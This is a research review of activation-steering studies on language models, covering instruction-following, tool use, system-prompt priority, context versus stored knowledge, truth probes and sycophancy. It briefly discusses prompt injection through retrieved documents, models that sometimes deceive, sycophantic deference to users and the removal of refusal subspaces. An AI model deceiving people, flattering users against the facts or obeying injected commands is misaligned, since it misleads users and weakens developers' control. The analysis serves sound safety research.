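Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, looked for a direction in activation space that separates responses that follow an instruction from those that do not. On tasks left out of training, the direction predicted compliance from activations at the start of the response with an AUROC of about 0.74 to 0.88. This means it ranked a compliant response above a non-compliant one about 74% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

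A direction learned from some kinds of instruction was close to chance at predicting whether the model would follow other kinds, and Heo and colleagues found no global dimension for instruction-following. Moving activations along the direction improved compliance slightly more than moving them along random directions. The direction was more closely related to the prompt's phrasing than to the difficulty of the task or instruction.

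*Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) describes a further difficulty in comparing successes with failures. A model may understand an instruction but fail because it cannot do the task. The study therefore records separately whether an answer is of the right type, even if it is wrong. For example, a model that named the wrong city when asked for a capital would show that it had understood what kind of answer to give.

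In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) computed a separate direction for each instruction. They ran the model on requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", with and without an added instruction to write valid JSON, and averaged the difference in activations at the last token. For format instructions, they then set the value along this direction to its average on prompts that contain the instruction. This is the same kind of overwriting that Minder and colleagues used, but at every token position.

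With no written instruction, steering raised compliance with format instructions from about 10% to about 30% across four models. Unsteered models given the written instruction complied 60% to 90% of the time, so steering reproduces only part of the instruction's effect. Adding steering to the written instruction clearly improved compliance further in two of the four models.

Steering allowed finer control over length. Raising the steering coefficient from 0 to 20 and then 40 shortened one model's film plot from 324 words to 81 and then 23. The steering direction came from general requests to be brief, but it also helped the model keep to specific limits of one to five sentences.

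Steering with these averages worked poorly for two kinds of instruction. It had little success with instructions to end the response with a particular sentence, because the sentence differs from prompt to prompt and is lost in the averaging. For instructions to avoid a word, the resulting direction made that word more likely, apparently because the difference in means had captured the mention of the word instead of the command to leave it out. Stolfo and colleagues solved the second problem by computing a direction for including the word and subtracting it. The knowledge-selection direction has a similar weakness, since much of it seems to reflect the presence of a passage.

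Like the context-sensitivity direction, these directions transferred from instruction-tuned to base models. In Gemma 2 2B, the directions from the instruction-tuned model steered the base model better than the base model's own directions did. But each direction is for one instruction, so these results do not imply that a common direction controls instruction-following in general. *SAIF* (2025) argues that adding such vectors controls instruction-following without explaining how it works, and instead steers with features from a sparse autoencoder.

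### The missing comparison with context directions

No study seems to have measured the angle between a direction for instruction-following and either of the two context directions. The closest evidence is the instruction part of the ContextFocus vector, which by itself made Llama answer from the context more often. This part is the kind of difference that Stolfo and colleagues compute, here for an instruction about which source to use. A direction for one instruction can therefore affect which source the model uses, but this result does not show that the same direction affects whether the model follows other instructions.

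With few new prompts, an experimenter could directly compare the context-sensitivity direction with directions for following instructions. These would include one for "Ignore the context" and others for unrelated commands, such as writing in capital letters or answering briefly, all computed at layer 16 of Llama. If the context-sensitivity direction resembled only the first, it would be specific to choosing between context and stored knowledge. If it resembled all of them, that would suggest a shared component for obeying commands, though the experimenter would first have to rule out that adding any sentence to the prompt changes the activations in the same way.

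### Steering the decision to use a tool

A model that can call external tools makes a related choice between answering from its own abilities and requesting a calculation, a web search or more information from the user. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, made five models begin each step with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search". They averaged the activations at the marker that opens each heading, then subtracted the average for a tool from the average for reasoning. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations should make it use the tool less, while removing the part of an activation that lies along the vector should make it use the tool more.

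The table shows the results for Llama-3.1 8B on mathematics, where the tool runs code, and on questions that need recent information, where the tool searches the web.

| Task and edit | Tool calls per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no edit | 1.93 | 51.0% |
| Mathematics, vector added | 0.35 | 48.3% |
| Mathematics, vector removed | 2.25 | 48.8% |
| Recent information, no edit | 2.05 | 56.0% |
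| Recent information, vector added | 1.50 | 45.0% |
| Recent information, vector removed | 3.87 | 44.0% |

The edits can increase or decrease the number of tool calls. Accuracy falls in both cases, even when the model searches more often for recent information, so the edits probably disturb more than the decision to call a tool.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the vector captures "something about the conditions under which the model defers to context". They reason that tools are described only in the prompt, so a model has no fixed representation of them from training. As support, they note that activations before tool calls do not line up consistently with the vector. Their explanation is a hypothesis, because they did not test knowledge conflicts or compare the vector with a context direction.

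Choosing to use a tool may not involve the same mechanism as choosing context over stored knowledge. A model decides to run code before there is any output to follow, and preferring a calculator to mental arithmetic differs from accepting a false statement in a passage. The vectors for code, search and questions to the user have cosine similarities of 0.32 to 0.64, but this is weak evidence of a shared component because each vector is a tool's average minus nearly the same average for reasoning. If the averages were unrelated and equally long, this subtraction alone would give a similarity of about 0.5.

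The vector captures more than the word in the heading. In Llama-3.1 8B, a code vector computed with ordinary headings removed 63.9% of tool calls when the model wrote its actions in JSON instead. A code vector computed with JSON removed only 15.5% when the model used headings, so the effect still depends on the prompt's format.

In Llama-3.1 70B, a trained classifier distinguished code steps from reasoning steps perfectly, but steering along its direction left 1.24 tool calls per question. Steering along the difference in means left only 0.24. A direction that predicts a behaviour well may therefore control it poorly, which could also be why Heo and colleagues' direction had only a small effect.

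The tool vector and the context-sensitivity direction would be easy to compare in Llama-3.1 8B, because both groups worked at layer 16. Adding the tool vector to prompts with a false passage would test whether the model switches to stored knowledge.

### Making a current rule override an old one

A prompt can also contain conflicting instructions. Developers put general rules in a system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over the user's messages. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced V-Steer, a method for cases where a model obeys the user instead, such as answering in French when the system prompt requires English.

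V-Steer does not use a direction in the residual stream. For each earlier token t, an attention head has a weight αₜ, which sets how much attention the token receives, and a value vector vₜ, which holds the information to be copied. The head's output is their weighted sum:

o = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_Tv_T.

The method runs the model once over the prompt to find the attention heads in which the user's command contributes more than the system's command to the score of the model's first output token. In those heads, it multiplies the stored value vectors of the system's command by a number above 1 and those of the user's command by a number below 1. For example, if the system's command contributes 2 and the user's contributes 6, doubling the first and halving the second gives 4 and 3, so the system's command now contributes more.

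The table shows how often three models followed the system prompt's instruction in one set of conflicts. For comparison, Zeng and colleagues added the sentence "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt.

| Model | No edit | Added sentence | V-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 6.6% | 10.8% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.1% | 11.8% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 4.9% | 31.7% | 92.0% |

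These gains are far larger than those of the knowledge-selection direction on IFEval, but V-Steer relies on much more information from the experimenter, who marks which words form each command and which one the model should follow. The method can favour either command. When one command came from a "CEO" and the other from an "intern", Zeng and colleagues used it to reduce obedience to the CEO from 42.1% to 14.9% in Llama-3.1 8B. Its success therefore does not show that the model has an internal direction for obedience or authority.

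*Turn the knob. Watch the fact go*, an online project, shows what can happen when the marked text contains a fact as well as a command. Its anonymous developer applied V-Steer to conversations in which one older user message held an outdated rule and another held a fact, such as an order number. V-Steer strengthened the current system prompt and weakened everything older than the prompt's last change. The table gives averages over ten models of up to 8 billion parameters, with the system prompt's values multiplied by four. A fact counts as lost if the correct word is no longer the model's first choice.

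| Reduction of older messages | Current rule wins | Facts lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% |
| 50% | 63% | 4% |
| 75% | 68% | 29% |
| 95% | 69% | 77% |

The mildest reduction produces most of the improvement, and stronger ones mainly impair recall of facts. In a further test, the developer kept the conversation the same but left the message containing the fact out of the weakened section. At the strongest setting, Llama-3.1 8B's recall of the fact then rose from 11% to 100%. The edit had weakened everything in the section, both commands and information.

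Steering a model toward its context could have the opposite problem, making it follow instructions it should ignore. Zeng and colleagues mention attacks that hide commands in retrieved documents, and a developer would want the model to use the facts in such a document without obeying the commands. Minder and colleagues suggest lower context sensitivity as a defence against attempts to override a model's built-in behaviour, but the developer's own system prompt is also part of the context, so the model might follow it less closely too.

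One experiment could test both concerns by putting a false fact and an unrelated command in the same passage, putting another command in the system prompt, and steering the model first toward its context and then toward its stored knowledge. If steering changed only whether the model used the false fact, the direction would be specific to choosing a source of information. If it also changed whether the model obeyed the commands, steering a model toward its documents would also make it easier for an attacker to control.

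## Evidence on honesty and truth

Steering a model toward its context or its stored knowledge can affect whether its answer is faithful, true, or honest. An answer is faithful to a source if it agrees with that source, true if it agrees with the world, and honest if the speaker believes it. Someone who misremembers a fact can give an honest answer that is false, and someone who reads a false passage aloud is faithful to it without lying.

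Applying honesty to a language model requires a proxy for what the model treats as true. The experiments on knowledge conflicts suggest using the answer the model gives when it is given only the question. For example, if a model answers "Joe Biden" when asked who won the 2020 US presidential election, that answer would be the proxy, even if a passage later added to the prompt names Donald Trump as the winner.

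| Answer with the passage | The question is taken to be about | Faithful to the passage | Names the real winner | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Biden" | The world | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The passage names Trump, but Biden won" | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Trump" | The passage | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Trump" | The world | Yes | No | No |

The last two rows contain the same answer, so the output alone cannot show whether the model was dishonest.

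### A planted falsehood as the correct answer

On the RGB benchmark, a model gets credit for repeating a false answer from retrieved passages. In the RGB examples that Lou and colleagues publish, steering changes the model's answer from Joe Biden to Donald Trump for the winner of the 2020 US presidential election, from Emmanuel Macron to Marine Le Pen for the winner of the 2017 French presidential election, and from June 2020 to June 2010 for the release date of GPT-3. All three changes count as improvements on the benchmark.

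The steered model follows its context more, so fewer of its answers are true. They are not necessarily less honest, because the prompt does not specify which source to use. A pupil given the same page in a reading test would be right to answer from the passages, and steering may have made the model more likely to treat the question as that kind of test.

Asking the model separately who won according to the passages and who won in reality would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the steered model answered "Trump" to the first question and "Biden" to the second, steering would have changed only how it handles an ambiguous question. If it answered "Trump" to both, steering would be overriding an explicit request for the truth. Even then, steering might have stopped the model from recalling "Biden" rather than made it assert something it still represented as false.

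The wording of an answer can also matter. When steered toward the context, Qwen gives a false publication date for the first Harry Potter book but attributes it with the words "The text says", while Llama gives a false number of episodes for a season of *The Flash* without attribution. Lou and colleagues' rule scores these two answers the same. With weaker steering, Llama's output was "The correct answer should be 23, not 360." This is the most informative of the three outputs, but the rule counts it as following neither the context nor stored knowledge.

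### Why stored knowledge need not be truer

In Lou and colleagues' experiments on factual conflicts, the context always contradicts a correct stored answer, so steering the model toward stored knowledge necessarily makes its answers more accurate.

When context and stored knowledge conflict in real use, either one can be correct. A model trained before the 2026 World Cup final would give an honest but wrong answer about who won if an edit made it ignore a correct news report.

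In one of Lou and colleagues' CRAG examples, which use real search results, steering the model toward the prompt corrected its answer for Abraham Lincoln's age at his inauguration from 51 to 52. So the same kind of edit can make answers more or less true, depending on the documents.

### Hallucinations and the two sources

Researchers often use "hallucination" to mean text that the supplied documents do not support, even if the text is true. Reducing hallucinations in this sense does not necessarily make a model more truthful.

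Islam and colleagues studied such hallucinations with their two scores, one for stored knowledge and one for the context. They used RAGTruth, which has 18,240 examples of question answering, summarization and information extraction, and a smaller set of 297 examples. Human annotators had marked the hallucinated parts of each response. The labels apply to particular models' responses, and of the three models in the study, only Llama-3.1 8B had them.

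On RAGTruth, stored knowledge had an average share of 0.54 in responses with hallucinations and 0.51 in responses without them, and the context had the rest. Islam and colleagues conclude that hallucinated responses align more with stored knowledge, while faithful ones are more balanced. But the difference is only three percentage points, and they do not report how much the shares vary between responses. With an average difference this small, the share would probably be a poor way to detect individual hallucinations.

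They then edited the scores while the model wrote new responses to 450 examples. They set the stored-knowledge score to 2.1, the context score to 1.94, or both. These values are close to the averages for responses without hallucinations. A larger Llama model judged the results.

| Edit | Responses judged hallucinated, out of 450 |
|---|---|
| None | 243 |
| Context score set to 1.94 | 221 |
| Stored-knowledge score set to 2.1 | 202 |
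| Both | 193 |

If the runs were independent, the difference between two such counts would typically vary by about 15 by chance. The reduction of 22 from editing the context score could therefore be noise, but the reductions of 41 and 50 are less likely to be. The experiment has no control that edits a random plane, so some of the improvement might come from holding any part of the activations near its usual value.

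Islam and colleagues write that an earlier method achieved a larger reduction, of 73. They subtracted 99 responses that became worse from 172 that became better to get this figure, which is not the same as counting hallucinated responses before and after. They also acknowledge that the stored-knowledge axis is not the only cause of hallucinations and does not fully explain them.

These results concern faithfulness to the supplied text. If that text is accurate, making a model rely less on stored knowledge should usually make its answers truer as well. On RGB, where the text is false, the same change should produce more false answers like "Donald Trump".

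### How researchers find truth directions

A direction that represents truth might show when a model gives an answer that it represents as false. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes the early research on such directions. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) subtracted the mean activation for false sentences from the mean for true ones. Moving a model's activations along directions of this kind while it answered questions reduced its factual errors.

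Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used the same difference, θ, to build a probe, which estimates how likely a sentence is to be true:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x)).

Here x is the activation for a new sentence. The probability is 0.88 when θ·x is 2 and 0.12 when it is −2. Marks and Tegmark used simple, uncontroversial statements that the models were likely to understand. The probes worked well across their datasets, and moving activations along the direction made a model more likely to call a false statement true.

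A probe like this may detect something that only correlates with truth. Schouten and colleagues cite critics who found that other truth probes failed on negated sentences, even when the training data included them. The critics also suggested that a probe might detect what people commonly believe.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines a related problem in models that sometimes deceive. In some trials, the true answer is also the answer the task prescribes, so a probe trained only on these trials cannot separate the two. In the final layer, directions from such trials and directions from a mixture of trials were 54 to 58 degrees apart (cosine similarity 0.53 to 0.59) across four versions of the experiment. According to the paper, this similarity does not itself measure how far a probe confuses truth with the prescribed answer. It also did not change in step with how often the models deceived.

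Minder and colleagues learned the context-sensitivity direction only from false contexts, so it could partly represent the choice between a true and a false answer, instead of the choice between stored knowledge and context. One test would use questions on which the model's stored answer is outdated and the passage is correct. Steering toward stored knowledge would still produce the outdated answer if the direction represents the choice of source, but would produce the passage's correct answer if it represents the choice between true and false answers.

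### Truth in the world and truth in the prompt

Schouten and colleagues tested whether truth directions respond to earlier sentences in the prompt, using Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. One dataset describes pictures that the model cannot see. For example, a prompt says that four children are playing in water, and the probe then evaluates the statement that the children are wet. The model has no stored facts about the picture, so the probe can only measure truth within the prompt. The other dataset consists of school science questions, whose answers the model may already have stored.

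The researchers trained a difference-in-means probe on science statements presented without context. In Llama 2 7B, the probe gave new statements an average probability of 0.49 without context, 0.71 when the preceding sentences supported them, and 0.31 when the preceding sentences contradicted them. The probe's direction thus responded to context even though its training data contained none.

The probe did not respond very selectively. Unrelated sentences changed the probability about 0.8 times as much as relevant ones, and random characters about 0.7 times as much. On the picture descriptions, a similar probe's output rose from 0.50 to 0.60 when the prompt called a supporting description correct, and to 0.61 when the prompt called the same description incorrect. This probe seems to have responded to the presence of the description, regardless of whether the prompt affirmed or denied it.

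Schouten and colleagues also edited activations in Llama 2 13B. When they moved the activations for a supporting sentence toward "false" along a truth direction, the probability of the statement that followed from it fell by up to about ten percentage points. The model therefore seems to use the direction, or something close to it, when it draws conclusions from context.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, ran a similar test on a newer and larger model, Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe on yes-or-no questions about basic facts, using the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They then measured how well the probe separated true from false answers at different points in a conversation:

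margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)],

where φ is the probe's score for an answer to question q. If a true answer scores 3 and a false one scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores are reversed, it adds −5.

Lampinen and colleagues began with a conversation in which the user declares an "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of the true answer to every question. The margin became negative, meaning the probe now scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so they trained a new one on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts to find a direction that tracked the facts in both.

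This more robust direction still reversed in longer conversations, but only for questions on the topic under discussion. In one conversation, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had not written either conversation; the experimenters inserted them into the prompt as if it had. The model's answers changed in a similar way:

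| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness conversation, general facts | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness conversation, its own topic | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakra conversation, general facts | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Chakra conversation, its own topic | 77.8% | 0% |

The chakra results are easier to interpret, since there is no settled answer to some of the questions about consciousness.

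How much the direction changes also depends on how the prompt presents a false claim. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed the direction. A story about a language model becoming conscious changed it more, but still much less than the conversations did. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the direction switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change in the model's knowledge.

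In these tests, the direction tracked real-world truth for general facts and for topics in an obviously fictional story. It tracked the position the model's role required when the model had a role in a conversation about the topic. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so results from small models may understate it.

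Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations. They also measured the activations after the model had received an answer, so these measurements do not show that the direction influences what the model writes. In separate experiments, they steered the model before it answered, and the same edit sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

A truth probe therefore could not easily settle whether the answer "Donald Trump" is dishonest. If the probe rated the answer as true, the model might still have "Biden" as its stored answer and be representing what is true according to the passage. A rating of false would be better evidence of dishonesty, but only if the question was clearly about the real world.

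### The unmeasured link between truth and context directions

No study seems to have measured the angle between a truth direction and either of the two context directions, or tested whether steering along one changes the value along the other.

*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) measures how context changes a model's representation of a statement's truth. For each statement, it calculates the difference between the model's activations for true and false, once with added context and once without, then compares the direction and length of the two difference vectors. This comparison doesn't show whether the change occurs along a direction that selects between context and stored knowledge.

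Zhang and Lin measured their nearly perpendicular angle against the output vector of a particular word, such as "Paris", rather than a general direction for truth, so it does not fill the gap either.

Steering would provide better evidence than the angle between directions. An experimenter could use the context-sensitivity direction to steer the model first toward the context and then toward its stored knowledge, and read a truth probe at a later layer each time. If the probe's output for "London is the capital of France" changed with the source, the model's representation of truth would depend on the source it was using. If only the model's answer changed, the model would be selecting its answer separately from representing whether that answer is true. The experiment would need both true and false passages, so that switching sources did not always mean switching between truth and falsehood.

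### Deference to a user's opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. It resembles deference to a passage because in both cases a claim in the prompt can override a stored answer. Zhang and Lin treat the two as the same phenomenon. Some of the false claims in their study are presented as facts and others as preferences, but their main results combine both kinds. Separate results would show whether stated facts and stated preferences change the activations in the same way.

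Following a passage probably differs at least somewhat from following a user's opinion, because a passage provides information the user may want the model to use, while an opinion also shows which answer would please the user. Zhang and Lin cite earlier research in which training on human feedback made models more likely to put a user's opinion ahead of the facts. Such training could strengthen a tendency to please users without affecting how a model uses documents.

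One could test this by presenting the same false claim as an encyclopedia passage, as the user's own belief, and as the belief of someone the user disagrees with. If steering toward stored knowledge reduced agreement with the claim equally in all three cases, the mechanism would probably be shared. If it reduced agreement only for the passage, sycophancy would need a separate explanation. The third case would help distinguish agreeing with the user from a tendency to repeat any claim in the prompt.

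*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for directions for deception and sycophancy. For each behaviour, it uses cosine similarity to measure how closely the directions found by five methods agree. These comparisons do not test whether deception and sycophancy share a direction.

### Side effects between behaviours

Changing one behaviour may affect another even if the two have different directions. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) removed the subspace for one kind of behaviour and measured the effect on others. They tested refusal and sycophancy, dividing each into categories.

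The refusal experiments used newly written requests in five categories: harmful, copyright, sexual, deceptive or malicious, and against policy. They also used an existing dataset with eight categories, including violence, hate and cybercrime. The "deceptive" category consists of requests for help with scams, phishing or misinformation, so it does not measure whether the model itself is honest. The sycophancy experiments used user statements about geography, history, mathematics, science or matters of opinion.

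For each category, Sharma and colleagues found a rank-2 subspace from pairs of contrasting prompts and removed it from the model's activations. They measured the effect on the model's preference between two fixed responses:

margin = log P(target response) − log P(alternative response).

For sycophancy, a lower margin means less agreement with the user. A change of −7 in the margin divides the odds of the sycophantic response by e⁷, or about 1,100.

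The table shows the effects between two of the sycophancy categories, opinion and science.

| Model | Opinion subspace removed: effect on science | Science subspace removed: effect on opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | −7.13 | +1.72 |
| Llama-3 8B | −1.30 | −5.27 |
| Mistral-v0.3 7B | −7.69 | −3.99 |

The effects are asymmetric in all three models, but not in the same way. In Gemma, removing the opinion subspace greatly reduces sycophancy about science, while removing the science subspace slightly increases sycophancy about opinions. In Llama, removing the science subspace has the larger effect. Refusal in Gemma shows a similar asymmetry. Removing the subspace for requests that violate policy lowers the refusal margin on harmful requests by 6.71, but the reverse edit lowers the margin by only 0.21.

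The overlap between two subspaces is symmetric, so it cannot explain these differences. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an edit has larger side effects if its subspace lies close to the directions associated with the model's final decision, but this does not fully explain the differences either. In Gemma, the opinion and geography subspaces are about equally close to the decision subspace, with smallest angles of 44.2 and 46.9 degrees. Yet removing the opinion subspace lowers the sycophancy margin by 7.1 to 8.3 across the five categories, whereas removing the geography subspace raises it by 1.0 to 2.3.

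The side effects that Sharma and colleagues found were all within refusal or within sycophancy. They did not test whether removing a refusal subspace changes sycophancy, or the reverse, and they did not test deference to a passage or honesty. Their results make side effects of context steering more plausible but do not show which behaviours it would change.

A direct test is possible in two of the models, Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B, because Minder and colleagues found a context-sensitivity direction in both. An experimenter could set the value along that direction to favour stored knowledge and measure the sycophancy margin, then remove a sycophancy subspace and measure how often the model follows a false passage. Both halves are necessary because an effect one way does not imply an equal effect the other way.
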